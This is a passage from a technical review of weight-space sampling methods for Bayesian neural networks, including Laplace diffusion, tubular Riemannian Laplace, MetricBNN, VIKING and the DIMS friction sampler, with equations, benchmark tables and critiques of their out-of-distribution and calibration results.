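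Moving the weights along $v_{\text{ker}}$ doesn't change the linearised network's predictions on the training data, because $J_nv_{\text{ker}} = 0$. The real network's predictions stay nearly unchanged only for very short steps. In the two-weight network, the step $(t,-t)$ from $(1,1)$ changes the product of the weights to $1 - t^2$, which is why the straight step of length 10 in the toy model ended at −49.

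The algebra is exact, but the claim that $v_{\text{ker}}$ causes most of the underfitting in real networks is empirical. For a network fitted to a sine curve, Roy and colleagues sampled the two parts separately and traced the underfitting to the null-space part. They also computed the GGN of a small MNIST network from increasingly large subsets of the data, which shrinks the null space, and found that the samples fitted the training data better. This second result is weak evidence that the null space is responsible, because adding data to the GGN also narrows the Gaussian in directions that were already constrained, so the fit should improve under almost any explanation.

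A Laplace approximation with a diagonal GGN is a better test of the theory, because the null space of a diagonal GGN does not match the Jacobian's. If the theory is right, linearisation should help less in this case, which is what Roy and colleagues report.

### Measuring distance by changes in the training predictions

The GGN can itself serve as a measure of distance. For a small step $v$,

$$\sum_n \|f(x_n,\theta+v) - f(x_n,\theta)\|^2 \approx v^{\top}G\,v,$$

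with $G$ the GGN for squared error. Two settings of the weights are then at distance zero exactly when a continuous path connects them without changing any training prediction.

The GGN is only a pseudo-metric because it gives zero length to some non-zero steps, whereas a Riemannian metric must give every such step a positive length. In the two-weight network, every route along the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ has length zero, however often it doubles back, so there is no unique constant-speed shortest path. The geodesic equation also requires $G^{-1}$, which doesn't exist. The Fisher metric avoids both problems by adding $\tau I$, but it then puts a positive distance between different weights that define the same function.

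Roy and colleagues kept the pseudo-metric and replaced geodesics with random walks. They showed that, if the stacked Jacobian has full rank, two smooth surfaces pass through the MAP estimate: one on which all weights give the same training predictions, and one on which every small move changes those predictions. They proved that a random walk on the first surface has zero predictive variance at the training inputs. The variance at any other input is positive if some weights on that surface give a different prediction there, which excludes the case where the weights differ only by symmetries that leave every prediction unchanged.

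The sampler they benchmarked, which they named Laplace diffusion, walks on the other surface, so it samples directions that do change the training predictions:

1. Start at the MAP estimate.
2. Use the Lanczos algorithm to find the largest eigenvalues $\Lambda$ of the GGN at the current weights, and their eigenvectors $U$.
3. Draw a standard Gaussian vector $\epsilon$ and move by a small multiple of $U(\Lambda + \tau I)^{-1/2}\epsilon$.
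4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the final weights as one sample.

In the two-weight network, each step is along $(w_2, w_1)$, at right angles to the curve where $w_1 w_2$ is constant. The sampler removes every reparameterisation direction, including those that should make the network uncertain away from the data, although David describes it as removing symmetry directions. With $f(x) = a + bx$ and unit noise, the directions it keeps give a standard deviation of 2.0 at $x = 3$, compared with 14.3 for the full posterior.

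Roy and colleagues tested the sampler on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,000 weights, for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and on a residual network with 270,000 weights for CIFAR-10. They ran up to 2,000 Lanczos iterations for LeNet, so the sampler moves in at most 2,000 directions at each step and in effect treats the rest as null. LeNet has fewer weights than the 600,000 outputs of the full MNIST training set, so the counting argument does not guarantee a null space. The theory therefore applies only approximately, to directions with very small eigenvalues.

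Laplace diffusion had a much lower test NLL than the other Laplace methods. On MNIST its NLL was 0.042, against 0.306 for linearised Laplace and 3.812 for sampled Laplace. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.345, against 0.614 and 0.997 respectively. (The FashionMNIST NLL of 0.001 in the main text must be a misprint, since the appendix gives 0.275 and the other scores are identical.) However, the linearised baseline was weak. It used only 20 samples and a prior precision tuned for sampled Laplace, and its MNIST accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 98.8% for the MAP network.

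The appendix adds more baselines, including SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its last stage. These are the AUROC values:

| Training set → OOD set | Laplace diffusion | Linearised Laplace | MAP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.911 | 0.715 | 0.907 | 0.949 |
| MNIST → EMNIST | 0.629 | 0.536 | 0.634 | 0.627 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.930 | 0.757 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
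| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.757 | 0.817 |
| FashionMNIST → EMNIST | 0.741 | 0.628 | 0.730 | 0.769 |
| FashionMNIST → KMNIST | 0.749 | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.851 | 0.837 | 0.873 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.876 |

Laplace diffusion beats linearised Laplace on every pair, but it is about equal to the MAP network on the first six pairs and worse on CIFAR-10. The sampler fixes the underfitting without adding useful OOD uncertainty, as one would expect from a method that leaves out the null space.

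### A tube along a valley

The Tubular Riemannian Laplace approximation puts one flat direction back. David models the posterior as a tube around a curve, the spine, that starts at the MAP estimate and follows the floor of a low-loss valley. In theory the prior controls the spread along the tube, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\tau$, and the data control its width. The algorithm computes the spine once and then reuses it:

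1. At the MAP estimate, find the $k$ directions of greatest curvature.
2. At the current point of the spine, find the direction $u$ of least curvature.
3. Take a short step along $u$, then correct for drift by moving down the part of the loss gradient perpendicular to $u$.
4. Carry the $k$ steep directions along to the new point, adjust them so that they stay perpendicular to the path, and compute the covariance there from the local curvature.
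5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the spine has $T$ points.
6. To draw a sample, pick a point on the spine using one Gaussian number, then add a Gaussian step in the $k$ steep directions, multiplied by a width factor $\beta$.

A geodesic from the MAP estimate drifts up the outer wall of a curved valley, but the correction in step 3 pulls this method's path back towards the valley floor. Once the spine has been computed, drawing a sample takes little computation. For networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations by their average and spread, the method also recomputes those statistics for every sample.

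David tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The OOD images for CIFAR-100 are house numbers from SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.036 | 0.095 | 0.803 | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.909 |
| Last-layer linearised Laplace | 1.479 | 0.364 | 0.874 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.912 |
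| SWAG | 1.006 | 0.092 | 0.803 | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.948 |
| Tubular Riemannian Laplace | 0.953 | 0.017 | 0.826 | 0.184 | 0.006 | 0.936 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.792 | 0.016 | 0.884 | 0.153 | 0.007 | 0.950 |

A single training run gives calibration about as good as an ensemble's, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the geometry. David chose the width factor and the spine's length by validation NLL, but set the prior precision of the Laplace baselines by marginal likelihood. On CIFAR-100 he chose $\beta = 4$, which makes the tube four times as wide as the measured curvature implies. That was the largest value in his published comparison, and the validation NLL was still falling there. A freely tuned width can have much the same effect as temperature scaling, which he did not include as a baseline.

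The out-of-distribution (OOD) results are weaker. On CIFAR-100, the tube's AUROC is well below that of last-layer linearised Laplace, which has the worst calibration in the table. David attributes this to a trade-off between an accurate posterior over weights and sensible behaviour far from the data.

A simpler explanation is that the tube leaves out nearly all the flat directions. It has one direction along the spine and, on CIFAR-100, 30 across it. The algorithm chooses the steepest directions for those 30, although David writes that the covariance across the tube also captures other flat directions. The spine is also short. Its 40 steps of 0.01 cover about 0.4 units along the valley, whereas a draw from the prior he used for the convolutional layers would have a length of about 200. The single flat direction could also be a symmetry, because rescaling the weights that feed into a batch-normalised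 unit doesn't change any predictions.

He also tested small tanh networks, where he could compute the full Hessian for the baselines. On 50 noisy points from a sine curve, the tube had an NLL of 0.03 and linearised Laplace 0.95. The training points covered the whole test range, so this experiment did not test uncertainty away from the data.

### Perturbing the weights and refining them

*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) finds flat directions without computing curvature. The method starts ten copies of the network at the MAP estimate and gives each a random direction in weight space. Each copy repeatedly takes a step of length 0.1 in its direction, then ten steps of gradient descent on the training loss. The random step raises the loss only through its component in the steep directions, and gradient descent mostly removes that component, so the copy moves away from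 the MAP estimate through weights that still fit the data.

Each walk yields 50 or 100 settings of the weights. To generate new ones quickly, the researchers train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress the weights to a short code and reconstruct them from it. The training loss keeps consecutive points of a walk at a fixed distance in code space and pushes other pairs apart. This is meant to straighten each walk into a line, in effect learning a deformation of weight space. To draw a new sample, the researchers pick one of the ten walks at random, pick a uniformly random point on the line in code space from the MAP estimate to that walk's end, and decode it.

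The result is a distribution over ten learned curves. The user sets how far the curves extend by choosing the size and number of steps, and neither the prior nor the likelihood determines this length. Reichlin and colleagues show that the spread of predictions grows with both step size and the number of steps, so its overall size doesn't estimate uncertainty until someone calibrates it.

The paper compares MetricBNN with ten other methods, including RLA. On six UCI datasets, MetricBNN's NLL was better than RLA's on two, equal on two and worse on two. On the Australian dataset, MetricBNN's accuracy was 50%, while deep ensembles reached 82%. RLA was at a disadvantage because the UCI networks used ReLU activations, and the geodesic equation does not hold where ReLU is not differentiable.

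On images, MetricBNN had a much lower NLL than RLA: 0.12 against 1.11 on MNIST, 0.58 against 1.20 on FashionMNIST, and 0.70 against 0.84 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, both methods varied only the last two layers of a ResNet-18. But the 2023 paper reported an NLL of 0.115 for RLA on MNIST, almost ten times lower than in this comparison. Reichlin and colleagues suggest that differences in network size and training explain such gaps. Their deep ensemble also had an NLL of 1.55 on CIFAR-10, while David's ensemble of the same architecture had 0.15. The rankings are not very informative because the baselines performed so much worse than in their published results.

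The OOD experiments apply the trained classifiers to rotated MNIST digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. MetricBNN's NLL was competitive with the other methods' for rotations up to 30 degrees and for some of the 15 kinds of corruption. No AUROC results are reported. On one-dimensional regression data with a gap, MetricBNN's samples did spread out in the gap.

### Learning one variance for each subspace

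Three of Roy's co-authors, including Miani, worked with him on these directions in different combinations, and the next method trains the network and its uncertainty together. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, use variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it approximates the posterior as well as it can. Their family is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance

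$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\,P + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2\,(I - P),$$

where $P$ projects any vector onto the null space at $\hat\theta$. One number sets the spread in all the flat directions and another sets it in all the rest. Training adjusts both, along with $\hat\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\right] - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $q$ is the Gaussian, $p$ is the prior, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart they are. The KL term pulls $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$ towards the width of the prior. If straight steps in the null space then worsen the training fit, the likelihood term reduces $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$, a correction that ordinary Laplace lacks. VIKING still samples along straight lines, but it can shrink the steps and move $\hat\theta$ to a region where they worsen the fit less.

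To draw a sample, the method splits a Gaussian vector into its two components. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, the vector $(0.8, -0.2)$ splits into $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the null space and $(0.3, 0.3)$ outside it. The method then multiplies each component by its own standard deviation.

For a large network, an exact projection involves the gradients of all the training examples. One can instead project onto the null space of each mini-batch in turn, which converges to the projection onto the null space that all batches share. That still takes at least one pass through the data for each sample drawn, and the null space changes whenever training updates $\hat\theta$. Fadel and colleagues therefore carry the projected vector over from one training step to the next, mix in fresh noise, and project it onto only the current batch's null space. Without the fresh noise, the network reached high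 training accuracy quickly but generalised worse.

For classification, they simplify further by replacing the Jacobian of all the outputs with the gradient of each example's loss, so each image removes at most one direction instead of up to ten. Their "null space" therefore includes directions that change training predictions. For an image of a 3, the network can move probability from 5 to 8 without changing the loss, as long as the probability of 3 stays the same.

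The main baseline is IVON, another variational method, which learns a separate variance for every weight. Fadel and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 these variances came out nearly identical. The comparison there is thus close to a test of two variances against one. With LeNet on the first two datasets and a residual network of about 220,000 weights on the other two, the NLL values were:

| Dataset | MAP | VIKING | IVON | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
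|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.410 | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.327 | 0.339 |
| SVHN | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.302 | 0.217 | 0.197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.407 | 0.817 | 0.445 | 0.406 |

VIKING is at or near the best value on every dataset except MNIST. It scaled to a network with 21.7 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where its NLL was 0.403 and IVON's was 0.656. Part of its lead over the MAP network comes from better training rather than better uncertainty estimates, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7% and the MAP network's was 82.4%.

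The published expected calibration errors (ECEs) are hard to use. When each bin of predictions is weighted by its size, the ECE can't exceed the error rate plus one minus the average confidence. On SVHN, last-layer Laplace had 94.6% accuracy and 94.3% average confidence, so its ECE should be at most 0.111, but the table gives 0.740. VIKING's value of 0.028 is possible. The methods' scores may not be on the same scale, which would undermine the claim that VIKING is much better calibrated on this dataset. Several ECE values in Roy and colleagues' tables exceed the same limit.

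### Testing the null space on its own

If reparameterisation directions supply OOD uncertainty, a method that samples only those directions should do well. Miani and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025 for networks that are already trained, and Fadel and colleagues include it in their comparison. Fadel and colleagues took the AUROC values below from the 2025 paper, except those for VIKING and IVON, so the values don't all come from the same networks.

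| Training set → OOD set | MAP | Null space only | VIKING | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.934 | 0.856 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| MNIST → EMNIST | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.918 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.728 | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| FashionMNIST → KMNIST | 0.791 | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| FashionMNIST → EMNIST | 0.659 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.739 |

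For networks trained on FashionMNIST, sampling only the null space raises the AUROC far above the MAP network's. Laplace diffusion, which leaves out the null space, gained at most 0.011 on the same pairs. For networks trained on MNIST, sampling only the null space is worse than the MAP network on two pairs and about equal on the third. VIKING, which samples both subspaces, beats the MAP network on all six pairs and IVON on five.

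Null-space samples also do badly on ordinary test images. On MNIST, the null-space method had an NLL of 1.225 and an average confidence of 81%, against 0.070 and 99.6% for the MAP network. Predictions on new digits can change even when the training loss stays fixed, because the network never trained on those digits. Sampling from the null space helps detect unfamiliar images only if it changes predictions more on them than on new images of the familiar kind, and no theorem guarantees that.

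Some of the spread across samples may also be spurious, because the null-space method and VIKING both take straight steps in weight space and then use the full nonlinear network. In the two-weight network, a straight step along the symmetry direction changes the prediction from $x$ to $(1-t^2)x$, so the spread grows with the size of the input. On a plot this would look like sensible uncertainty far from the data, although following the symmetry exactly would leave every prediction unchanged. AUROC does not show whether the spread comes from this error or from real disagreement between functions that fit the data equally well. Sampling along the curved surface of equal predictions would remove the error.

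## Adding friction so that samples stop at a minimum

In 2026, Jacobsen and colleagues built the dissipative minima sampler (DIMS). It starts each particle at the trained weights with a random velocity, as RLA does, but adds gravity and friction. Gravity pulls the particle down the loss surface, and friction slows it so that it comes to rest among the weights that fit the training data best.

They object that a geodesic in RLA keeps a constant speed and so never comes to rest. The user has to choose when to stop it, and the endpoint depends on that choice. Time 1 is not completely arbitrary, though. Doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the initial velocity, so the samples match the Laplace Gaussian close to the MAP estimate only if the geodesic stops at time 1.

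### Gravity and drag

DIMS follows the equation

$$\ddot c = -\left(\dot c^{\top}H\,\dot c + \kappa\right)\frac{\nabla L}{1+\|\nabla L\|^2} \;-\; \eta_0\sqrt{T}\;\dot c, \qquad T = \tfrac12\,\dot c^{\top}G\,\dot c,$$

where $T$ is the particle's kinetic energy under the gradient metric $G$. Setting $\kappa$ and $\eta_0$ to zero gives the plain geodesic equation.

The constant $\kappa$ is the strength of gravity. Unlike the geodesic term, gravity always points downhill. Its sideways pull is strongest where the gradient has length 1, at $0.5\kappa$, and falls to about $0.1\kappa$ where the gradient has length 10. A particle on a nearly vertical wall therefore mostly drops, and its weights hardly change. If the particle starts at a global minimum with velocity $v$, gravity keeps its loss from rising more than $\|v\|^2/(2\kappa)$ above the starting loss, because at that height it would have no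 kinetic energy left. Jacobsen and colleagues set $\kappa = 1$ in every experiment.

The last term is friction. It acts against the motion and grows with the square of the speed, like air resistance on a fast-moving object. (One expanded formula in the paper drops the factor of one half in $T$, which only rescales $\eta_0$.) On level ground a particle with initial speed $s_0$ slows according to

$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{1 + k s_0 t}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac1k \ln(1 + k s_0 t), \qquad k = \frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt2}.$$

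Friction with a fixed coefficient would slow the particle exponentially. DIMS uses a coefficient that depends on speed so that the particle travels farther before it settles. With a fixed coefficient and a flat metric, the equation becomes the heavy-ball method, a classic way of minimising a function with momentum. DIMS is therefore close to restarting the network's training with momentum and a random push.

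The level-ground formula also gives the spread of the samples along a flat valley:

| Initial speed | Geodesic, time 1 | DIMS, $\eta_0 = 0.1$, time 50 | DIMS, $\eta_0 = 0.1$, time 100 | DIMS, $\eta_0 = 0.5$, time 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 41 | 51 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 51 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 17 |

The geodesic preserves the Gaussian's width in this direction. With DIMS, the distance a sample travels depends mostly on the friction coefficient and hardly at all on its initial speed. Doubling the prior's standard deviation would double the initial speeds but move the samples only about 10 units farther in the 50-unit case. Few samples would end near the trained weights, where the posterior density is highest.

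### What the three theorems guarantee

Let $E = T + \kappa(L - L^*)$ be the particle's total energy, where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Friction reduces $E$ at the rate $2\eta_0T^{3/2}$, so $E$ never increases. The first theorem follows from this, assuming that the loss is smooth and that the set of states with no more energy than the starting state is compact, which keeps the particle from escaping to infinity. Under these assumptions, the particle's speed tends to zero and its position approaches the set of points where the gradient is zero. If every saddle point also has a direction of negative curvature, these limits are almost always local minima. The starting point doesn't matter, which is an advantage over RLA. But a local minimum can have a high loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a sample fits the training data well.

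A particle can approach a set of minima without stopping at any one of them. *Fast optimization via inertial dynamics with closed-loop damping* (Attouch, Boţ and Csetnek, 2020) studies a particle on a line, in a bowl with a flat bottom, where friction grows as a power of the speed. If the power is at least 1 but less than 2, the particle settles at a point. If the power is 2 or more, the particle crosses both ends of the flat bottom infinitely often, although its speed tends to zero. DIMS uses a power of 2. In the table above, the particle with an initial speed of 10 covers another 10 units between times 50 and 100, so the sample still depends on when the simulation ends.

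The second theorem puts a limit on the waiting time. The kinetic energy falls below a chosen threshold $\epsilon$ no later than

$$t_0 + \frac{E(t_0)}{2\eta_0\,\epsilon^{3/2}}.$$

For an initial speed of 10, $\eta_0 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound comes to 250,000 units of time. On level ground the particle would need about 99, and most of the experiments stopped at 25 or 50. The bound applies only to the first moment at which the particle is slow, which can occur halfway up a slope as well as at a minimum, so it does not establish Jacobsen and colleagues' conclusion that the dynamics converge in finite time.

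The third theorem sets a minimum for the length of the path on the loss surface:

$$\text{length} \;\ge\; \frac{T(t_0) + \kappa\,\Delta L}{\sqrt2\;\eta_0\,E(t_0)},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the starting loss minus the final loss. For a particle that starts at a global minimum and ends at another, $\Delta L = 0$ and $T(t_0) = E(t_0)$, so the bound becomes $1/(\sqrt2\,\eta_0)$. That is 7.1 for $\eta_0 = 0.1$ and 1.4 for $\eta_0 = 0.5$, whatever the initial speed. The bound applies to the distance travelled and not to the distance between the two ends, so a particle that rolls back and forth and returns to its starting point can satisfy it as well.

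### The prior removes most of the minima

Jacobsen and colleagues motivate DIMS with the large, connected sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. These sets often extend to infinity, which violates the compactness assumption in the first theorem. The researchers point out that a Gaussian prior restores compactness, because its penalty on large weights makes the loss rise in every direction far from the origin.

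But the same penalty also makes the loss differ between solutions that fit the data equally well. The toy network with output $w_1w_2$ and target 1 has a whole curve of perfect solutions. Once the loss includes a prior with precision $\tau$, only two minima remain, close to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, because every other point on the curve has a larger weight norm. With the prior, the set that DIMS provably approaches is usually a collection of isolated points. Removing the prior doesn't help in classification. If a network can separate the training classes perfectly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the softmax loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

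With friction, every particle in the model $f(x) = a + bx$, trained on a single point at $x = 1$, ends at the MAP estimate, though only after a very long time. For example, with $\eta_0 = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, a particle that starts along the model's flat direction with velocity 10, a one-standard-deviation draw when $\tau = 0.01$, climbs the gentle slope of the prior to a distance of roughly 25 by time 11. It is back near 10 at time 25, and by time 50 it has passed the minimum and reached about −7. The theorem holds here, but the final samples have no spread, although the true posterior has a standard deviation of about 14 for the prediction at $x = 3$.

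So the variety among DIMS samples depends on the prior being weak enough, or the integration short enough, that the particles haven't yet slid back to the minimum. This brings back the arbitrary stopping time that the friction was meant to remove. In a real network, the samples can also vary because the particles end in different valleys, which can't happen in a linear model.

Jacobsen and colleagues caution that DIMS "is not a traditional approximate posterior", since it deliberately samples only the ridges where the true posterior is highest. It is designed to leave out the width that a posterior still has in directions the data constrain. A collection of networks that all fit the training data as closely as possible will tend to be overconfident on familiar inputs with noisy labels.

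### Regression and the banana data

The regression experiment uses the one-dimensional dataset from the earlier geodesic papers, with the 52 points between 1.5 and 3 held out. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units. Jacobsen and colleagues trained it with dropout, switching off a random 20% of the units at each training step. In their plots, RLA is very uncertain in the gap but fits the training points less well. DIMS is also uncertain there and still fits the training points. They report no scores for this comparison.

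They also started both samplers from an untrained network with random weights. As the theory predicts, DIMS samples still reached good fits and RLA samples did not. But the DIMS samples varied less in the gap than when they started from trained weights. The researchers think the downhill pull dominated the motion, so the samples explored less.

The banana data experiment used a network with four hidden layers of 16 units and 50% dropout. It drew 50 samples with very low friction ($\eta_0 = 0.01$) and ran each to time 100.

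| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.4% | 0.275 | 1.5 |
| Sampled Laplace | 49.4% | 941 | 50.6 |
| Linearised Laplace | 52.5% | 57.2 | 47.2 |
| RLA | 86.5% | 0.351 | 5.5 |
| DIMS | 85.5% | 0.412 | 7.8 |

In the plots, DIMS has the highest predictive variance away from the data, higher than RLA over much of the plane. On ordinary test points, DIMS performs slightly worse than RLA, and both perform worse than the single trained network.

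Sampling noise affects the linearised baseline far more than it did in the tabular experiments of Bergamin and colleagues, because the baseline averages only 50 draws from an extremely wide Gaussian. An exact average would have kept the MAP network's 88.4%.

### Six tabular datasets

On the six UCI datasets, the networks had three layers of 16 units and trained with 50% dropout for 10,000 epochs. DIMS ran to time 50 with $\eta_0 = 0.5$ throughout. These test NLL values are averaged over five seeds. The paper's main results table omits the MAP network, whose scores appear only in an appendix.

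| Dataset | MAP | Linearised Laplace | RLA | DIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.485 | 5.446 | 0.776 | 0.422 |
| Glass | 1.070 | 4.097 | 2.309 | 1.317 |
| Ionosphere | 0.234 | 2.591 | 0.634 | 0.724 |
| Waveform | 0.315 | 1.287 | 0.416 | 0.299 |
| Australian | 0.314 | 0.789 | 0.712 | 1.258 |
| Breast cancer | 0.062 | 1.662 | 0.185 | 0.117 |

DIMS beats RLA on four datasets and loses on Ionosphere and Australian. Lowering the friction to $\eta_0 = 0.1$ reduces its NLL on Ionosphere to 0.608, which is slightly better than RLA's, though the difference is within the error bars. Jacobsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust and needs only minor tuning. But the same change raises the NLL on Vehicle from 0.422 to 0.791, which is no better than RLA's.

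The single MAP network has a better NLL than RLA on all six datasets and than DIMS on four. Dropout seems to have removed most of the overconfidence of the 2023 MAP networks, and with it most of the geodesic methods' advantage on these datasets.

A likely reason is that the starting weights were not at a minimum of the loss that the samplers use. On Vehicle, the MAP network classifies 75.8% of its training points correctly, while the average of the RLA samples gets 93.2% and the average of the DIMS samples with low friction gets 98.9%. Averaging can raise accuracy, but probably not by this much. The network was trained with dropout, which minimises a different loss. The samplers don't use dropout, so both can continue to fit the training data, and DIMS is designed to continue until it reaches a minimum. The 2023 image experiments may have had the same problem to a lesser extent.

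This extra fitting leads to overfitting on some datasets. On Ionosphere, DIMS has an NLL of 0.010 on the training data and 0.724 on the test data, against 0.059 and 0.234 for the MAP network. On Vehicle, the extra fitting helps, and test accuracy rises from 73.3% to 77.8%. The comparison with the MAP network doesn't isolate the effect of adding uncertainty in either case, because the samples also fit the training data more closely.

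### LeNet and the choice of Hessian

The image experiments use LeNet, with about 44,000 weights, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The initial velocities again come from a Laplace Gaussian. The researchers estimated the Hessian from 1,000 randomly chosen training images and compared three Hessian approximations on MNIST, using one trained network.

With a diagonal Hessian, the initial velocities were so large that neither RLA nor DIMS could finish within the solver's error tolerances. With KFAC, ordinary sampled Laplace fell to chance (9.9% accuracy), while RLA reached 90.8% and DIMS 94.6%. A low-rank Hessian, built from eigenvalues of the full matrix, raised sampled Laplace to 56.4% and RLA to 95.3%, and reduced RLA's NLL from 1.564 to 0.609. DIMS hardly changed, with 95.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.271 instead of 0.232. This is expected, because its friction removes most of the difference between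 fast and slow starts. Depending less on the Hessian approximation is useful in practice, because an exact Hessian is infeasible to compute for a large network.

Jacobsen and colleagues used the low-rank version for the remaining experiments, with $\eta_0 = 0.1$, an integration time of 50, and 100 samples per method.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST NLL | FashionMNIST ECE |
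|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.991 | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.888 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.564 | 11.50 | 0.408 | 0.147 | 53.52 | 0.825 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.860 | 2.608 | 0.127 | 0.385 | 11.64 | 0.555 |
| RLA | 0.953 | 0.609 | 0.042 | 0.767 | 9.210 | 0.220 |
| DIMS | 0.950 | 0.271 | 0.035 | 0.814 | 1.443 | 0.149 |

DIMS is better calibrated than the other samplers on both datasets, but the MAP network does better than all of them, including DIMS, on every metric. On MNIST, the DIMS average makes more than five times as many errors as the network it started from.

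The particles had probably not come to rest, because running them longer still changed the NLL. Stopping at time 25 instead of 50 improved this MNIST network's NLL from 0.271 to 0.209. A second network, with $\eta_0 = 0.5$, had an NLL of 0.161 at time 25 and 0.306 at time 100. The researchers correctly say that the running time matters little compared with the gap between DIMS and RLA, but a near doubling of the NLL is not small compared with the MAP network's NLL of 0.034.

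Longer paths also require more computation. These particles run 25 to 100 times as long as a geodesic in RLA, although they slow down and so need less careful integration towards the end. The paper gives no running times in seconds, but it reports that solving the differential equation takes the most computation and that the tight tolerances are a bottleneck at low friction.

### Ranking unfamiliar images

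The strongest results for DIMS are its AUROC values. This table adds the MAP network, which the main results again omit, from the appendix.

| Training set → OOD set | MAP | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | RLA | DIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → EMNIST | 0.877 | 0.638 | 0.728 | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.956 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.882 | 0.979 |
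| FashionMNIST → EMNIST | 0.684 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| FashionMNIST → KMNIST | 0.769 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 0.586 | 0.779 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.699 | 0.433 | 0.430 | 0.574 | 0.781 |

DIMS beats every Laplace method on every pair, often by more than 0.1. Both sampled and linearised Laplace score below 0.5 on the FashionMNIST-trained network, so they tend to be less uncertain about digits and letters than about clothing. These two methods classify only 14.7% and 38.5% of ordinary clothing images correctly. Their predictions on familiar inputs are already mostly noise, which leaves little room for unfamiliar inputs to look more uncertain, so beating them is only weak evidence for DIMS. RLA is a stronger baseline, though in these reruns it scores well below its 2023 values on the FashionMNIST-trained network.

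DIMS does better than the MAP network on five of the six pairs. The gains are large on two of them (0.084 on MNIST → EMNIST and 0.082 on FashionMNIST → MNIST) and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the other three.

These gains depend on the random seed. The appendix repeats the experiment with two more seeds and the higher friction coefficient of 0.5. With the second seed, the MAP network has the higher AUROC on all six pairs, whether DIMS runs to time 25 or time 100. With the third, DIMS is ahead on four pairs, behind on one and level on one. Over all three seeds, DIMS wins nine comparisons, loses eight and ties one.

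The MAP network scored 0.877, 0.981 and 0.961 on MNIST → EMNIST for the three seeds, a wider range than the gain from DIMS on that pair. The main results table gives an error of 0.0002 for the DIMS score of 0.961, but this covers only repeated sampling around one trained network, not variation between training runs. DIMS scores varied much less across the seeds, from 0.961 to 0.970, so DIMS may help after a poor training run even if it doesn't improve on a good one. Three seeds are too few to tell, especially as the friction changed along with the seed.

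DIMS closely resembles retraining with momentum, so the most informative baseline would be a deep ensemble, whose members are also separate low-loss solutions. Jacobsen and colleagues compare DIMS only with methods based on the Laplace approximation. They also omit the Fisher-metric version of RLA, although they present their own dynamics as another way to correct the same bias.

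## What near-exact posteriors do away from the data

DIMS is designed to depart from the posterior. Researchers defend most other geodesic methods by arguing that their samples fit the true posterior more closely than a Gaussian does. But a closer fit helps away from the data only if the true posterior is uncertain there, and more uncertain than on familiar inputs, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee.

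Training data constrain a network's function near the training inputs, but elsewhere the prior and the architecture largely determine the predictions. In the earlier model $f(x) = a + bx$, trained on a single point at $x = 1$, raising the prior precision from 0.01 to 1 lowers the exact posterior's standard deviation at $x = 1$ only from 1.00 to 0.82, but at $x = 3$ it falls from 14.3 to 2.2. Both posteriors are exact, so a better approximation would not help in choosing between them.

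### Exact inference in very wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the common assumption that a Bayesian network must be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. In their opening thought experiment, only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. A little data from one small region is enough to identify the right function, and the uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including at inputs nothing like the data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a posterior containing functions that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on the rest.

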